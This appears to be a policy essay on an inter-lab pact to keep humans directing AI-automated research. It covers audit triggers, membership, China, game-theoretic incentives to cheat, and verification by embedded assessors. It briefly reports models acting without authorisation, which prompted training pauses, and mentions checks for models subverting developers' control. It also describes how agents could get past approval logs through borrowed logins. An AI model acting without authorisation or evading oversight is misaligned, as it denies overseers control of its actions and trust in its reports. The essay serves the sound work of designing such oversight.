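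Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pausing scheme, which differ in who decides whether a lab should pause and in their risks under antitrust law. If pausing is voluntary, only public pressure makes a lab stop, and that requires the public to learn of the test results. If the labs sign an agreement to pause under stated conditions, each may still run its own tests and interpret the results in its own favor. The labs could instead use one auditor for all their models and agree to pause if any model fails. Finally, the law could require both the tests and the pause.

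The shared auditor looks like the best version for labs acting without a law. It would apply one threshold to every lab, which the labs' own frameworks do not. It could also tell the other labs that a model had failed without revealing how the developer built it. Even so, competitors would learn from the notice that the capability was within reach, which is commercially useful.

Alaga and Schuett meant their trigger for dangerous capabilities in general, but it could be adapted to automated AI research. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could hire the same auditor. The auditor would take a research project that a lab's staff had finished but never published, and give a new model only the materials the staff started with. The model would fail if it chose its own question, ran the experiments and produced a result that expert reviewers, not knowing which result was whose, rated at least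 as highly as the staff's.

Say a Google model fails in March. Google stops letting its models choose research questions, though its scientists can still use them for work that people direct. The auditor notifies Anthropic and OpenAI, which restrict their models in the same way. All three then set up an approval system for research questions, and the auditor tests it by submitting flawed proposals. When a lab's reviewers catch nine out of ten, its models may propose questions again, but from then on a person has to approve each one.

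In this example, the trigger starts a lasting duty instead of a temporary pause. Like the thresholds in the labs' own frameworks, the test would miss a lab that let a weaker model choose its research. The duty would therefore also need to start if the auditor found a lab running research at scale with nobody directing it.

Adding members also makes this kind of trigger go off more often. Suppose each lab tests four models a year, and 5% of tests wrongly fail a model. With two labs, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. With six labs it is 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%, and each alarm would stop all six. If a model had to fail twice before the auditor notified anyone, and the errors were independent, the chance for six labs would fall to about 6%.

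The labs also have to decide how early the trigger should come. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly the point when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. But they see a risk in waiting for it, because AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed it had passed this one. They would therefore try out moderate pacing immediately.

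An approval rule puts little burden on the labs today, so it may not need a trigger and could take effect when they sign. The pact could keep its triggers for more burdensome limits, such as a cap on computing.

### Which labs to include

Four memberships seem plausible, and each leaves somebody out.

| Members | Reason to start with them | Who stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Both endorsed the July statement, and only two companies have to agree | Google, Meta, xAI and every other developer |
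| The six Accord signatories | Their leaders have already signed one document together | Amazon, Microsoft, newer US labs and all foreign labs |
| All US frontier labs | No American rival at the frontier is free of the limits | Chinese and European labs, and new entrants until they qualify |
| US and Chinese frontier labs | They do most of the world's frontier development | Developers elsewhere, and people who build on downloaded models |

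A pact between two labs would be the quickest to negotiate but the easiest for others to exploit. According to Amodei, American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a long pause by Anthropic and OpenAI could give Google the lead. The two labs could keep an approval rule longer if it slowed them only slightly. The pact could then serve as a trial that other labs could join.

The six Accord signatories would be a better start, but they are an odd group for this purpose, because Nvidia mainly sells chips to the other five and some companies that build models are missing. Employees of Thinking Machines and Inherent signed the July statement, for example, but neither lab belongs to the Forum or the Accord. A pact that listed its members by name would become outdated whenever a new lab caught up. It could instead define a frontier lab by the computing it uses for training, but only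 a law could cover newcomers automatically, because a contract can't bind a company that hasn't signed it.

Open-weight developers, which release models that anyone can download and run, create another gap. A lab could follow the approval rule while building such a model, and a company outside the pact could then download it and let it direct research. That company would still need enough chips for the experiments, so the gap is mainly a problem with well-funded outsiders. Restricting open releases could close the gap, but the pact would probably lose members. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta had supported a letter in favour of open weights days before the July statement. Anthropic did not sign that letter, though it says it has never advocated a ban on open weights. A pact on human direction would do better to regulate how signatories conduct their own research and not restrict what they release.

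The labs could also agree that the limits start only once certain companies have signed. This protects early signatories, but a long list gives every company on it a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs 44 named states to ratify it, and 30 years after it opened for signature it still isn't in force. A pact might instead start when three of the four leading labs have signed, and let them leave if the fourth hasn't joined within a year.

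### Whether a pact would protect incumbents

Critics of the July statement suspected the big labs of trying to keep smaller competitors out, which The Next Web calls "not a proven motive". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the more specific complaint that Amodei later called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself. The labs' lobbying doesn't help their case. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

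Some of this suspicion is justified. If every lab slows by the same amount, whoever is ahead stays ahead. An approval rule also has fixed costs, such as keeping logs and paying auditors, which would burden a start-up more than Google. Applying the rule only to labs that train the largest models would exempt most newcomers and put the burden on incumbents. That doesn't address Karpf's worry about who writes the rules. If the labs set the threshold themselves, they could lower it to cover a smaller rival they wanted to hold back, so an outside body should set it.

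The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky had a simpler objection, quoted by The Next Web, "It is their company. They could just stop." He has a point about short pauses. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents of their models acting without authorisation, according to Fortune (2026). But a lab would lose much more in a long pause if its rivals kept going, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains. Still, the labs didn't have to wait for the government before drafting terms for stopping together.

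### How long the US could slow down without China

The economist Christian Catalini raised the most common objection, also in The Next Web: "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the US can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". President Trump told reporters that the US was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026).

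How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated it at about four to eight months. If the US stopped completely, the group thought China would need about a year to catch up. Catching up would take longer than the lead itself because Chinese companies make much of their progress by using American discoveries and by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the lead is six months and China needs twelve to close it, Chinese labs would be progressing half as fast as American labs had.

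*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI report by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), estimated that China would need around six months to catch up. It doesn't suggest that Chinese labs would slow down without American models to copy. Both figures are rough, but together they suggest that a complete US halt could last between six months and a year before a Chinese lab drew level.

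An approval rule would use up the American lead much more slowly than a pause would. Suppose the lead is six months and Chinese labs progress as fast as American ones did before the pact. If the rule slows American labs by a tenth, they lose about three days a month, and the lead lasts five years. If AI-directed research became so productive that keeping people in charge halved a lab's relative speed, the lead would last one year. The absence of Chinese labs from the pact is therefore a strong objection to a long pause and a fairly weak one to an approval rule today, but it gets stronger the more the rule slows American labs.

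The AI Futures Project gives other reasons for the US to slow down first. China might follow because it also wants AI to be safe. If China didn't follow and was about to take the lead, the US could speed up again. American companies also can't yet protect their models against foreign governments, so if they race ahead, they may be building systems that China will soon steal. If they used a slowdown to improve their security, the US might even end up with a larger lead when it mattered most. This last argument is the most speculative, because it assumes that labs would improve their security faster than Chinese spies improved their methods.

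In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the US has other ways of restraining China, and supports three bills that Amodei endorsed, including the Chip Security bill. Export controls on chips could make a US-only pact last longer, but they may also make it harder to persuade Chinese labs to join a broader one.

Including China would gain far more time. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the US and China would be enough to begin with and that many other countries would follow them. Scher and colleagues agree that those two have to start, but estimate that a US-China agreement without global enforcement would last only a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. They propose offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and using sanctions if that failed. These are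 tools for governments. Companies couldn't impose sanctions on a lab in Beijing, and their own governments might object if they tried to negotiate with it.

Anthropic's June essay said that a meaningful pause needed labs in several countries. China's public response in September was discouraging, with its foreign ministry accusing the American labs of "fearmongering". This is perhaps unsurprising, since Amodei's essay that month had said that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world. It will be hard to persuade Chinese labs to join by arguing that they must not win.

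### What has followed since July

The labs' leaders have moved closer to agreement. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a three-step plan, though companies needn't take the steps strictly in order. Each lab would admit embedded assessors. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, so the head of the company most conspicuously missing in July now supported at least the general idea.

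The US government has done less. The White House Accord contains no limit on pace. Amodei credits the White House with taking steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which is probably the nearest thing to the international effort that the employees requested. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (November 18, 2026), Leicht described support for pacing in Washington and San Francisco as a "fragile consensus" and complained that nobody knew what "pacing" meant in practice.

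In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei proposed a law that would make labs wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. His estimates are medians of very wide ranges. If the wait began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept it throughout. Anthropic's six-week delay to training would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight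 underestimate.

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead allows. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. This is close to a conditional commitment between governments, except that the US would go first.

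Anthropic's conditional offer has become harder to interpret. In June the company expected to slow or temporarily pause if its rivals verifiably did so. In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", although he still wanted to slow it down. The two statements may be compatible if he meant only a general halt, or a pause that authoritarian states would ignore. A lab that wanted to accept the June offer would first have to ask Anthropic whether it still included a pause.

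## Why a signatory would cheat, and when it would not

A lab that signs a pact still has the same rivals and the same reasons to outrun them. Anthropic wrote of a possible pause that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". To defect is to break an agreement, openly or secretly, while others keep it. Under a pact on human direction, a defecting lab might let its agents choose the research questions and have an employee sign the approvals afterwards. A lab that never signed could let its agents choose openly, but a signatory that cheats also benefits from rivals who hold back because they think it is holding back too.

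### A single quarter

An invented example shows how strong the temptation to cheat can be. Two labs have signed a pact. Every quarter, each lab either complies or secretly lets AI direct its research ("automates"). The table gives the first lab's payoffs, which include profit and anything else it cares about, such as safety. The rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival complies | Rival automates |
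|---|---|---|
| **Lab complies** | 10 | 2 |
| **Lab automates** | 16 | 6 |

If the rival complies, the lab earns 16 by cheating and 10 by complying. If the rival cheats, the lab earns 6 by cheating too and only 2 by complying. The lab does better by cheating in both cases, and the rival can make the same calculation. Both labs therefore cheat by automating and earn 6 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had complied.

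This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. In July, Axios used the term for the labs' position. If the labs played for only one quarter, signing a pact would make no difference, because it wouldn't change any of the four payoffs.

### Many quarters

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same players face the same choice repeatedly, so each can respond to what the other did earlier. Suppose each lab complies until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then automates its research permanently.

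Let d be the weight a lab gives to the next quarter compared with this one. If d is 0.95, a payoff of 10 next quarter is worth 9.5 today. Complying forever, with a payoff of 10 each quarter, is worth 10 + 10d + 10d² + …, which adds up to 10/(1 − d).

A lab whose rival discovers its cheating after L quarters earns 16 in each of those quarters and 6 in every quarter after that. In today's terms, this is worth 16(1 − d^L)/(1 − d) + 6d^L/(1 − d). Multiplying both values by (1 − d) shows that complying pays at least as well as cheating when:

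10 ≥ 16(1 − d^L) + 6d^L

The right-hand side simplifies to 16 − 10d^L, so the condition is d^L ≥ 0.6. The 0.6 is the extra 6 per quarter that a cheater earns before discovery, divided by the 10 per quarter it loses when its payoff falls from 16 to 6.

With d at 0.95, the condition holds for nine quarters (0.95^9 is about 0.63) and just fails for ten. The rival can therefore deter cheating even if discovering it takes a little over two years. Detection doesn't have to be certain either, since a constant chance of about 8% per quarter is enough.

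*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), reaches a similar result for two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. With the paper's illustrative payoffs, a 32% chance of discovery in time is enough to make a secret advance unprofitable. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. If one successful breach could be catastrophic, a pact needs much more monitoring than it takes to make cheating unprofitable.

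The threat to retaliate also has to be believable. In the example it is, because a lab that discovers cheating gets 6 by automating and only 2 by continuing to comply. But if AI-directed research were so dangerous that each lab got only 1 when both automated, the honest lab would do better to keep complying, and the cheat might count on that. This problem is awkward for a safety pact because the obvious way to retaliate is to automate, which is what the pact exists to prevent.

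Even when the threat is believable, repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If both labs are already automating, neither gains by complying alone. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that the players still need some way to settle on cooperation. A pact can help by specifying what every lab should do and when to start.

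### A contest that might end

The nine-quarter figure depends on the labs expecting to compete for a long time. A lab that thinks recursive self-improvement is close may expect the competition to end soon. Suppose there is a 20% chance each quarter that the competition ends and neither lab earns anything afterwards. The chance that it continues to the next quarter is then 80%, so d falls to 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. Since 0.76² is about 0.58, discovery after two quarters is too late, and the rival has to find the cheating within one. If detection is random, the rival needs a 47% chance of catching the cheat each quarter, up from 8%.

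In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then at OpenAI, warned that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a one-off game, which would weaken the incentive to cooperate.

A permanent prize for the winner makes cheating more tempting. Suppose the prize is worth 200, as much as five years of earnings under the pact. The labs have equal chances of winning it if they behave alike, but a lab that cheats alone has a 75% chance. If the contest has a 20% chance of ending in any quarter, the prize adds 20 to each lab's expected quarterly payoff when they behave alike (0.2 × 0.5 × 200) and 30 to a lone cheat's. Complying together is now worth 30 a quarter, cheating alone 46 and automating together 26. The condition becomes d^L ≥ 16/20, or 0.8. With d at 0.76, discovery after one quarter is too late to deter cheating.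 If the payoffs build up evenly over the quarter, the rival must discover the cheating within about ten weeks.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) suggests that competition for commercial leadership may create most of the danger from racing. It models three labs that compete for this prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Racing labs get through the dangerous period of development in 18 months, whereas a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. If racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, removing the competition for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If racing carries a 25% risk, it closes 69%. Labs in the model also race because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the competition has less effect if this other cause is removed first, and averaging the results for the two orders gives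 65% and 44%. The inputs are assumptions, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. In the model, the White House Accord doesn't slow the race, because its audits leave each lab with as much to gain from speed as before.

The invented example also makes cheating easier to deter by assuming that a cheat loses its whole advantage when discovered. If its head start kept its later payoff at 8 instead of 6, the threshold would rise from 0.6 to 0.75. With d at 0.95, the rival would have five quarters to discover the cheating instead of nine. If the head start kept the payoff at 10 or more, detection would not deter the cheat, however fast it was. The penalty therefore has to take away the lead as well as stop it from growing.

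A deadline that is short enough when the labs sign may also become too long later. In Gan's model of two countries, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. After two years of a mutual pause, it would need only 5.7 months, because both countries keep adding chips. In the paper's main example, the countries would voluntarily keep the pause for about 19 months, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth to them. Labs under a human-direction pact would keep training models, so these figures don't apply directly. But better agents would get more done in a month of secret research, so a pact should shorten its deadlines as models improve.

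### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on responsible development: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside.

Trust is a lab's confidence that its rivals will comply. It doesn't help in the one-off example, because a lab that is certain of its rival's honesty still gets a higher payoff by cheating. Trust matters once a penalty makes cheating on an honest rival less attractive than complying. Suppose a fine cuts the lone cheat's payoff from 16 to 8. If p is the chance that the rival complies, complying is the better choice when 10p + 2(1 − p) is greater than 8p + 6(1 − p), or when p is above two thirds. The leading labs have all weakened promises to pause, so it would be hard for any of them to be that confident without evidence, such as approval records that outsiders can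 check.

A lab's exposure is what it loses by complying while others cheat, and it depends partly on the lab's financial commitments. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A lab with bills of that size needs its revenue to keep growing, so it can't afford to fall behind for long. An approval rule that adds only hours to large decisions keeps exposure low, while a cap on computing would raise it.

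Advantage is what a lab gains by cheating while its rivals comply. This advantage is probably large in AI, because the leading American labs are so close together that a small gain could change which one is ahead. In 2018, OpenAI tried to reduce this kind of pressure by promising that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it.

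Publishing results would reduce the advantage more directly. In Gan's model of three labs, if every lab published its capability findings at once, they would slow to the pace set by the common rule, because none could get ahead. In practice, publication takes time, labs would withhold some results, and foreign rivals would read the rest. A pact could still require a lab that broke the rule to publish what it learned by breaking it.

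The two remaining factors are the benefit of mutual compliance and the harm of mutual defection. Both seem to favour compliance in automated research, since every lab would suffer if people lost control of AI, and all would benefit if customers and governments trusted their models. However, each lab acts on its own estimate of the danger. Askell and colleagues note that a less cautious company sees less harm in cheating, which gives more cautious companies reason to distrust it. A pact could narrow these differences by having the same assessors report incidents and near misses to every signatory.

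### When human direction costs little

All of this assumes that a lab gains a lot by taking people out of the decisions. If agents often choose bad experiments, the lab may gain very little. If a lone cheat earns 11 instead of 16, for example, the threshold falls to 1/5. The rival then has five quarters to discover the cheating, even with a 20% chance each quarter that the contest ends.

If a lone cheat earns only 9, the game becomes what game theorists call a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma. A lab that expects its rival to comply wants to comply too, and automates only if it expects the rival to automate. The labs would need reassurance more than punishment, so a pact that let them see one another's approval records might be enough. If complying were better whatever the rival did, the labs wouldn't need a pact.

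The gain from cheating may be small for now, since Anthropic's tests on past research sessions suggest that a lab that handed every decision to its agents would make many good decisions worse. But a lab that cheated carefully would hand over only the decisions its agents make well, and those are becoming more common. The payoff from cheating could rise from 9 to 16 while the pact was in force, so the labs should agree on penalties while they don't expect to need them.

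Fear of disaster can also make restraint worthwhile. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-maximising firms that risk a disaster if they get too far ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the only stable outcome is a race. At medium risk, the firms may either race or pace themselves. At high risk, only pacing is stable, even though no government or contract requires it. Secrecy weakens this result, because the longer a firm can hide its internal capabilities, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

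The labs' behaviour in the summer of 2026 gives this some support. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, they seemed to compete over which could look more attentive to safety, according to Fortune (2026). After OpenAI announced a pause in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards already prevented behaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI evidently thought the pause was worth making alone. But the pauses were partial and followed embarrassing public failures, so they don't show that a lab would accept a lasting limit before anything had gone wrong. Fortune also noted that both companies were wary of slowing so much that they lost customers.

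A pact can also fail because the labs would rather all automate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game of this kind, in which two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each. Only the accumulated risk of disaster makes restraint worthwhile. Over the whole race, players who are always safe earn 59 each, and players who are always unsafe earn 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better only if the risk of disaster is above about 13%. A lab in that position that put the risk at 5% would have no reason to sign, however good the monitoring was.

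### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

The chemical industry provides a test of how companies behave under a shared code that nobody enforces. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In October 1989 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but let companies choose their own pollution targets. Each company assessed its own progress annually. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but never did so in the programme's first decade.

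In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of the programme with other chemical companies. Their data, from the US government's inventory of toxic emissions for 1987 to 1996, covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated what a facility of a given size and sector would normally emit, and measured how far each facility's emissions were above or below that level.

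Members polluted more than comparable firms, and they were also larger, better known and more often in dirty sectors. This fits the worry that poor performers join a code to deflect criticism. Members then cleaned up more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. The whole industry was improving, and its toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. After the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members.

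The study is better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left during those years, so this test had little statistical power. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

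Later research was less favourable to the programme. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between firms that chose to join and those that did not. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

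Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010, found that the change had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, so an effect is hard to detect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an auditor is enough, since an auditor can confirm that a company has the required procedures without making them work.

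King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to inspect one another's plants. The institute had twice given its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, credited it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute also had fewer members than Responsible Care, and regulation limited competition between them. King later advised, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from outsiders, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules.

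The chemical industry's experience applies best to a pledge or an unenforced code. A lab planning to automate its research would have good reason to sign one, because customers and regulators couldn't easily tell it from an honest signatory. The comparison is weaker for a contract that binds three or four labs and provides for an arbitrator, because so few rivals can watch one another more closely than 130 chemical firms could.

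The labs' position is worse, though. A chemical company that shirked saved the cost of cleaning up, whereas a lab that cheated might beat all its rivals. King and Lenox could also check companies against public emissions data, but nobody publishes comparable figures on who directs a lab's research.

### Writing terms that make cheating pay less

Reporting intervals should be short, because a lab can start cheating the day after it files a report. In the example where the contest might end, the rivals have about five months to respond after the first breach, if we count in months instead of whole quarters. With quarterly reports, three of those months could pass before the next report arrived, leaving two to check it, settle any dispute and respond. Monthly reports would leave four. Annual reports would be too slow in that case, although they would be quick enough if the labs expected to compete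 for decades.

Responses to apparent breaches should be graduated, because some will be mistakes. Askell and colleagues point out that companies may break an agreement unintentionally, and that the line between keeping and breaking it may be unclear. They recommend some forgiveness, so that one error doesn't lead to escalating distrust.

With the invented payoffs and d at 0.95, a pact that never goes wrong is worth 200 to each lab, and having no pact is worth 120. If there is a 5% chance of a false alarm each quarter and any alarm ends the pact for good, its value falls to about 161, which removes nearly half the benefit over having no pact. If an alarm only suspends the pact for two quarters, the value is about 193.

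Two quarters of suspension are also just enough to deter a lab from cheating if its rival would catch it after one quarter. The cheat gains 6, then loses 4 in each of the next two quarters, and those losses are worth about 7.4 today. If it could cheat for a year before discovery, the suspension would have to last nine quarters. Quick detection therefore lets a pact use milder penalties, which labs are more likely to accept and to impose. The drawback of suspension is that both labs may let AI direct their research until it ends. A missed report should first lead to an extra inspection, and a penalty that falls only on the cheat would be better than suspending the rule.

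The labs should also start with a narrow pact. It might at first require human approval only for the largest training runs, and extend that requirement to research agendas a few months later. The AI Futures Project would phase in its safety-research requirement in the same way.

Starting with a smaller pact reduces what a lab loses if it misjudges a rival, but it doesn't make cheating less tempting relative to complying. If the pact covers 25% of the research, the gain from cheating and the loss from retaliation both shrink to 25% of their full size, so the threshold stays at 0.6. A lab that complied for nine quarters while its rival cheated would lose about 7 under the smaller pact, compared with about 30 under the full one.

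Good behaviour while the stakes are low is only weak evidence of what a lab will do later, because a patient cheat would also comply at first. The pact should therefore set the dates of its later steps in advance, and tighten its reporting before it adds duties that are more profitable to break. It should also avoid a fixed end date. In the last quarter no lab would have to fear retaliation, so each would expect the others to cheat. That would remove the reason to comply in the quarter before, and so on back to the start. A rolling term that renews every quarter unless a lab gives notice avoids this, as long as the notice period is no longer than the time it takes to catch a cheat.

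## Detecting and penalising a breach

Frequent reports and graduated penalties deter cheating only if someone can tell a true report from a false one and someone has the power to act on the finding. Under an agreement to keep humans in charge of AI research, each lab would report its decisions, an outsider would check the reports, and a neutral body would decide whether a lab had broken the rule and, if so, the lab would be penalised.

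### What a lab would report

Each month a lab could list every large training run it started and every safeguard it changed. It would attach the approval records, showing when the agents made each proposal and when a person approved it. A checker would compare the list with the lab's central logs. If the logs showed 26 large jobs but the lab had reported only 24 approvals, it would have to explain the other two jobs.

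This comparison won't expose an employee who has let an agent use their login, because every job will appear to have a human approver. The timing of the approvals might, since someone who approves long plans within seconds, at all hours, is probably not reading them. The report should state how long each proposal was open and how many the approver refused, and the checker should question approvers about a few randomly chosen decisions.

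A lab should have to report its own breaches within days of discovering them, and face a smaller penalty if it does. Without the smaller penalty, a manager who finds an unapproved run in the logs has a good reason to keep quiet. The full reports would reveal research plans, so they should go only to the checker. The other signatories need only the number of decisions the checker examined and the number that failed.

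Better hardware may eventually make the logs harder to fake. Fist and colleagues want the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology, set up hardware for testing it and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Such tools might confirm how much computing a job used, or that a lab hadn't left a run out of its records. Someone would still have to question the approver to find out whether they understood the proposal, because the tools couldn't establish that.

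### Who could check it

Outside testers used to see mainly finished models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in September 2026 that this approach misses risks that arise during training and internal use, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model (*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*). The argument is even stronger for checking that humans direct the research, because testers cannot learn from a finished model who approved its training.

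Labs have begun to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators with nearly the same access as an employee. Amodei pledged in his September essay that Anthropic would have them, partly to verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six METR staff have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

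OpenAI's version is narrower. The pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The terms below come mainly from the companies and assessors themselves, including Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

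| Checker | Access | Independence | Right to publish | Could it see who directs research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Takes no payment, but Anthropic admits it voluntarily | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Probably, if it looked |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and staff, for four months | Works within rules of access agreed with OpenAI | Two reports, with confidential details removed | In part |
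| METR at OpenAI | One very large training run at first | Sets its own priorities within that run | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | For that run only |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff | Nothing on internal-only models | Hardly |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Some findings | No |
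| Auditors under the White House Accord | Not specified | Each company hires its own | None specified | Only if the January standards cover it |
| Whistleblowers | Their own work and their team's | Depend on the lab for their jobs | Protected mainly when they report to officials | Yes, for their own team |

METR's staff at Anthropic are the best placed to detect a breach. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, so METR could look at approval records and talk to the people who signed them. Six people could also check the decisions in the time available. The invented lab described earlier makes 16 decisions a week on training runs and safeguards and 40 on research questions, or about 240 a month. At half a day each, checking them all would take roughly 120 working days, and six people have about 126 in a month.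 Checking every decision on training runs and safeguards, but only a quarter of those on research questions, would take fewer than 60.

Gyges doubts that METR can be a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit. The financial ties look weaker. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff, and is funded by individuals, charities and public bodies. For its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR accepted only free use of Claude, mostly for analysing data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving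 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably ask it to leave. A pact could fix this by having the signatories jointly appoint the assessor for a set term, so that no lab could dismiss it for finding something embarrassing. The signatories could also rotate the assessor's staff between labs. The social ties would be harder to remove, because few people understand frontier training well enough to audit it and many of them know one another.

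One assessor has already worked with several labs. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of the risks from agents the companies used internally, which METR published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Any of the four could have withdrawn partway through, but under a pact, withdrawing during an inspection should count as a breach.

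None of OpenAI's assessors is assigned to check whether people direct the company's research. Apollo comes closest, because it will examine training records and whether models used inside OpenAI have tried to subvert their developers' control. An agent that approved a run with its manager's permission would not be subverting that control, so Apollo could see evidence of the approval and have no reason to report it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and could learn who approved that run but not the others. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI is backing away from Altman's stronger promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

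The lab's own staff are the cheapest checkers. They would know if an approver had stopped reading proposals, while an auditor might take months to find out. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviewing potential whistleblowers and giving them legal protection might be enough to verify how a lab uses its computing power, if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties.

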